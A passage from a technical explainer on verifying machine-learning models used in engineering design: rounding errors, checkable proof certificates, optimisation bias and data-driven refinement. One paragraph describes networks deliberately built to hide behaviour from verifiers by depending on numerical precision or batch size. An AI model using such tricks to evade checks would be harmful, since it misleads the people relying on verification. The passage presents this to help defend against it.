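Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until the verdict was about to change, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. An engineer who checks a fixed limit with some margin is unlikely to be so close to the boundary. A search for the optimum moves its thresholds towards the boundary, but with an accuracy of 0.05 it will rarely come within a millionth of it.

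Exact arithmetic, as in Z3, removes the verifier's rounding errors but not those in the deployed code, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks exactly. They discuss two alternatives. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds also contain the rounded results. Or the designer can restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps, which can eliminate the rounding error. They warn against checking a slightly larger neighbourhood in the hope that it covers the error. A margin is safe only if it is derived from the deployed code's arithmetic, as in the calculation for the 100 trees.

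Some of this has improved. The two best tools in the 2026 verification competition gave only one wrong answer between them. Szász and colleagues also found that a 2021 attack on the verifier's arithmetic failed against several verifiers based on bound propagation, though it still worked against MIPVerify.

A result about the model may still fail to hold for the deployed code. Szász and colleagues built networks designed to change their behaviour depending on the numerical precision or the order of additions. On a graphics card, one of them classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when it received ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it received one at a time. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, and all ten missed the hidden behaviour in two of the four types of network. Nobody would train such a network by accident, so this result matters most to people who receive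 networks from suppliers they don't trust.

Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds hold for the running code if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the code, and the code never changes that order. Newer work such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounded computation directly.

Another approach is to verify the program itself instead of the formula. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 C programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, it's more practical to verify the formula with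 a margin and then test the code.

### Proofs that another program can check

If the engineer runs the model on a counterexample and the assertion holds, they can discard the counterexample and search again with a small margin. An unsat answer comes with no input to run, so the engineer has to trust the solver. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found wrong unsat answers in several solvers, including Z3, SMLP's default.

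A solver can support its answer with a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check. For a neural network, this record is a tree, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. Each fork splits a neuron into its two cases, and each end point lists the number to multiply each linear constraint by so that they add up to a contradiction.

The proof in Section 3 that the two-neuron network never outputs less than 0 needs only one split, on h₂. Its certificate would list h₁ ≥ 0 twice for one case, and h₁ ≥ 0 twice and x ≤ 1 once for the other. Without searching, the checker adds up the bounds in each case and confirms that both results contradict y < 0 and that the two cases cover all possibilities. However, a certificate needs an entry for every split, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025)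 points out that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker uses floating-point numbers too. Researchers have since built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes as the first for neural networks. This checker only works on small networks because it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use.

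Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, took a different route. Their verifier combines Marabou with a separate solver for the logical part and writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program called Carcara then checks them with exact arithmetic. They compared PICID with NeuralSAT, which also produces proofs, on 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 90 minutes each:

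| | PICID on 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems decided | 155 | 180 |
| Unsat answers | 110 | 135 |
| Unsat answers with a proof that passed | 98 | 58 |
| Average time to reach an unsat answer | 618 s | 76 s |
| Average time to check a proof | 1,014 s | 2,816 s |
| Arithmetic in the checker | exact | floating-point |

NeuralSAT is much faster, but PICID backs more of its answers with a checked proof. In the wider evaluation, on networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons, PICID gave one wrong unsat answer, on a safety certificate for a controller. The proof for that answer contained a marked gap at the doubtful steps. Carcara rejected two other proofs outright. In both situations the user gets a warning instead of a false guarantee. The proofs don't cover PICID's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search, so an error there could still go unnoticed.

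Philipp extended Z3, a general SMT solver, to write certificates. AI agents wrote two checkers for these certificates, with formal proofs that the checkers are correct. Both the certificates and the checkers handle linear arithmetic. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers from the verification of 20 software packages, and checking took about as long as the verification itself. These answers were about programs, so they don't show how long the certificates for a trained model would be. Philipp also found a solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it was given. A checker therefore has to compare the assumptions in the certificate with the original formula.

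SMLP users don't need a proof for each of the thousands of solver calls. A returned setting depends on a single unsat answer, from the last counterexample search. The engineer can certify that call or repeat it with a second solver. A "no" also depends on one unsat answer, from the last candidate search, and on counterexamples that the engineer can run through the model.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

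Suppose 100 settings all have a true quality of 5, and the model's errors are random with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 5.5 on average, though that setting's true quality is still 5. With 10,000 settings, the highest prediction rises to about 5.8. The search picks the setting whose quality the model overestimates most, and that overestimate grows as the search covers more settings. In a real model, neighbouring settings share much of their error, so there are fewer independent chances for a large one. But an exact solver covers the whole domain, so it won't miss a high prediction.

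Uneven data make the effect worse. Suppose 90 of the 100 settings lie close to training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other ten lie far away and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. One of those ten will have the highest prediction about 97% of the time, and the highest prediction will average about 5.8. Fang and Serra's optimisation bias, described in Section 5, arises in this way. Sparse data also cause problems in verification. Kumar's models broke the distance rule in a region with almost no training sites.

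A stability radius protects against deviations in the knob setting, but not against a model that overestimates the output across the whole stability region. If the model in the spike-and-plateau example is 0.8 too high everywhere around p = 4, the real system can fall to 4.7 instead of the guaranteed 5.5, even though every solver answer was correct. The radius covers model error only if the error acts like a shift of the knob. For example, if the circuit behaves like the model with the knob moved by 0.1, a radius of 0.5 still leaves 0.4 for manufacturing deviations.

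If the engineer knew that the model's error never exceeds some amount e in the region, they could subtract e from the guarantee and apply the rest to the system. Test data don't provide this bound, because they show typical errors and can miss the largest one. In Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm study, the solver found a weak spot where the error was more than twice the worst error on held-out examples.

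### Measuring where it matters

The first protection is to choose the training data well. SMLP includes several methods from the *design of experiments*, the branch of statistics that plans which cases to measure. A full factorial design tries every combination of a few values of each variable, so eight variables with three values each take 6,561 runs. A Latin hypercube of 50 runs divides each variable's range into 50 intervals and puts exactly one run in each, so it tests 50 different values of every variable.

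With hundreds of variables, even a careful design may cover too little of the space to train an accurate model. SMLP can first select a subset of variables that are informative about the output without duplicating each other. It can also search the existing data for regions that matter for the output, so the engineer can take more measurements there.

Nobody knows in advance where the solver will find its solution, and Brauße and colleagues report that there are usually few training points near it. They therefore added a *refinement loop* to SMLP:

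1. Find a stable setting on the model.
2. Measure or simulate the system at points in its stability region.
3. Add the results to the training data and retrain the model.
4. Solve the problem again.

The model only has to be accurate where it affects the answer. The new measurements are also a fair test of the old model, because it was not trained on them. Suppose the solver gives a lower bound of 7, but the lowest measurement is 4.6. After retraining, the model should no longer predict 7 there, and the solver will probably return a different setting. The engineer can stop when the measurements in the stability region meet the requirement.

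The measurements have to cover the inputs as well as the knobs, since a setting that works at room temperature may fail at 100 °C. If 30 random cases all pass, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such cases fail. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 cases, all passing. This conclusion is weaker than the solver's, but it applies to the real system.

The loop corrects the model only where the model overestimates quality. If a setting has a true quality of 8 and the model predicts 4, the solver never proposes it, so nobody measures it. The loop can therefore end with a setting that works but is far from the best, and the accuracy ε does not measure this loss. Spreading the initial measurements widely reduces the risk.

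### Limits based on data and prediction error

If measurements are expensive, the engineer can forbid settings far from the data. For training points d₁ to dₙ and a chosen distance ρ, the constraint is

|p − d₁| ≤ ρ or |p − d₂| ≤ ρ or … or |p − dₙ| ≤ ρ.

Requiring a solution to be near at least one data point stays within linear arithmetic if each variable has its own distance limit, but a thousand data points add a thousand alternatives. Limiting each variable to its range in the data is simpler but much weaker. Kumar's domain matches those ranges almost exactly, yet it still contains the nearly empty region that motivated the distance rule.

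In SMLP's specification, a constraint that keeps the knobs near the data belongs in η, where it restricts only the choice of setting. If the constraint also limits the inputs, it has to go into the assumption α, and the guarantee no longer covers operating conditions far from the data. For example, the proof would not cover a temperature that nobody measured, although the device may well encounter it. For inputs, it's better to measure the missing conditions than to constrain them.

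Varshney and colleagues used a softer version for tree ensembles that steers the search towards cases close to the data. Kumar sees such data-aware verification as a middle ground between a proof about the model and a statement about the physical world.

The engineer can also subtract an allowance for error from the prediction. If s(p, x) estimates the model's typical error at each point, the requirement f ≥ T becomes

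f(p, x) − 2·s(p, x) ≥ T.

The estimate s can be a small decision tree trained on the errors at held-out points, which keeps the formula linear if f is a tree ensemble or a ReLU network. In the example with 90 well-measured settings and ten remote ones, the allowance is 0.2 for the well-measured settings and 1.0 for the remote ones. A remote setting then ranks first about one time in six, instead of 97% of the time. But s is also a learned model, and it has the least information where the data are sparse.

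Kumar suggests combining solver proofs with *conformal prediction*, which uses the errors on held-out cases to put a band around each prediction. A 95% band contains the true value for 95% of new cases if they resemble the held-out ones. A setting that a solver picked for its high prediction doesn't meet this condition, so the true value can lie outside the band much more than 5% of the time. The band is more trustworthy for a setting that the engineer chose before looking at the predictions.

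### Have chosen settings worked on real devices?

The best way to judge the whole approach would be by the share of solver-chosen settings that met their requirements when engineers measured them. Brauße and colleagues write that SMLP has helped suggest safe and optimised configurations for a number of Intel devices, but in their paper on the tool they don't report how many suggested settings were measured or how many passed. For the use of SMLP in circuit-board design, they cite a 2021 study by Alex Manukovsky, Yuriy Shlepnev and Zurab Khasidashvili on signal integrity in 112-gigabit links.

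When researchers could compare the model's predictions at chosen points with the true values, as with Fang and Serra's marketing plans and the robot arm, the model often erred in the direction the search favoured. Neither study used stable settings or SMLP's refinement loop, so their results don't give a success rate for SMLP. A company using SMLP could publish one with little extra work, since it has to measure its devices anyway. For example, if 20 out of 20 independently chosen settings passed, the true success rate would be at least 86% with 95% confidence.
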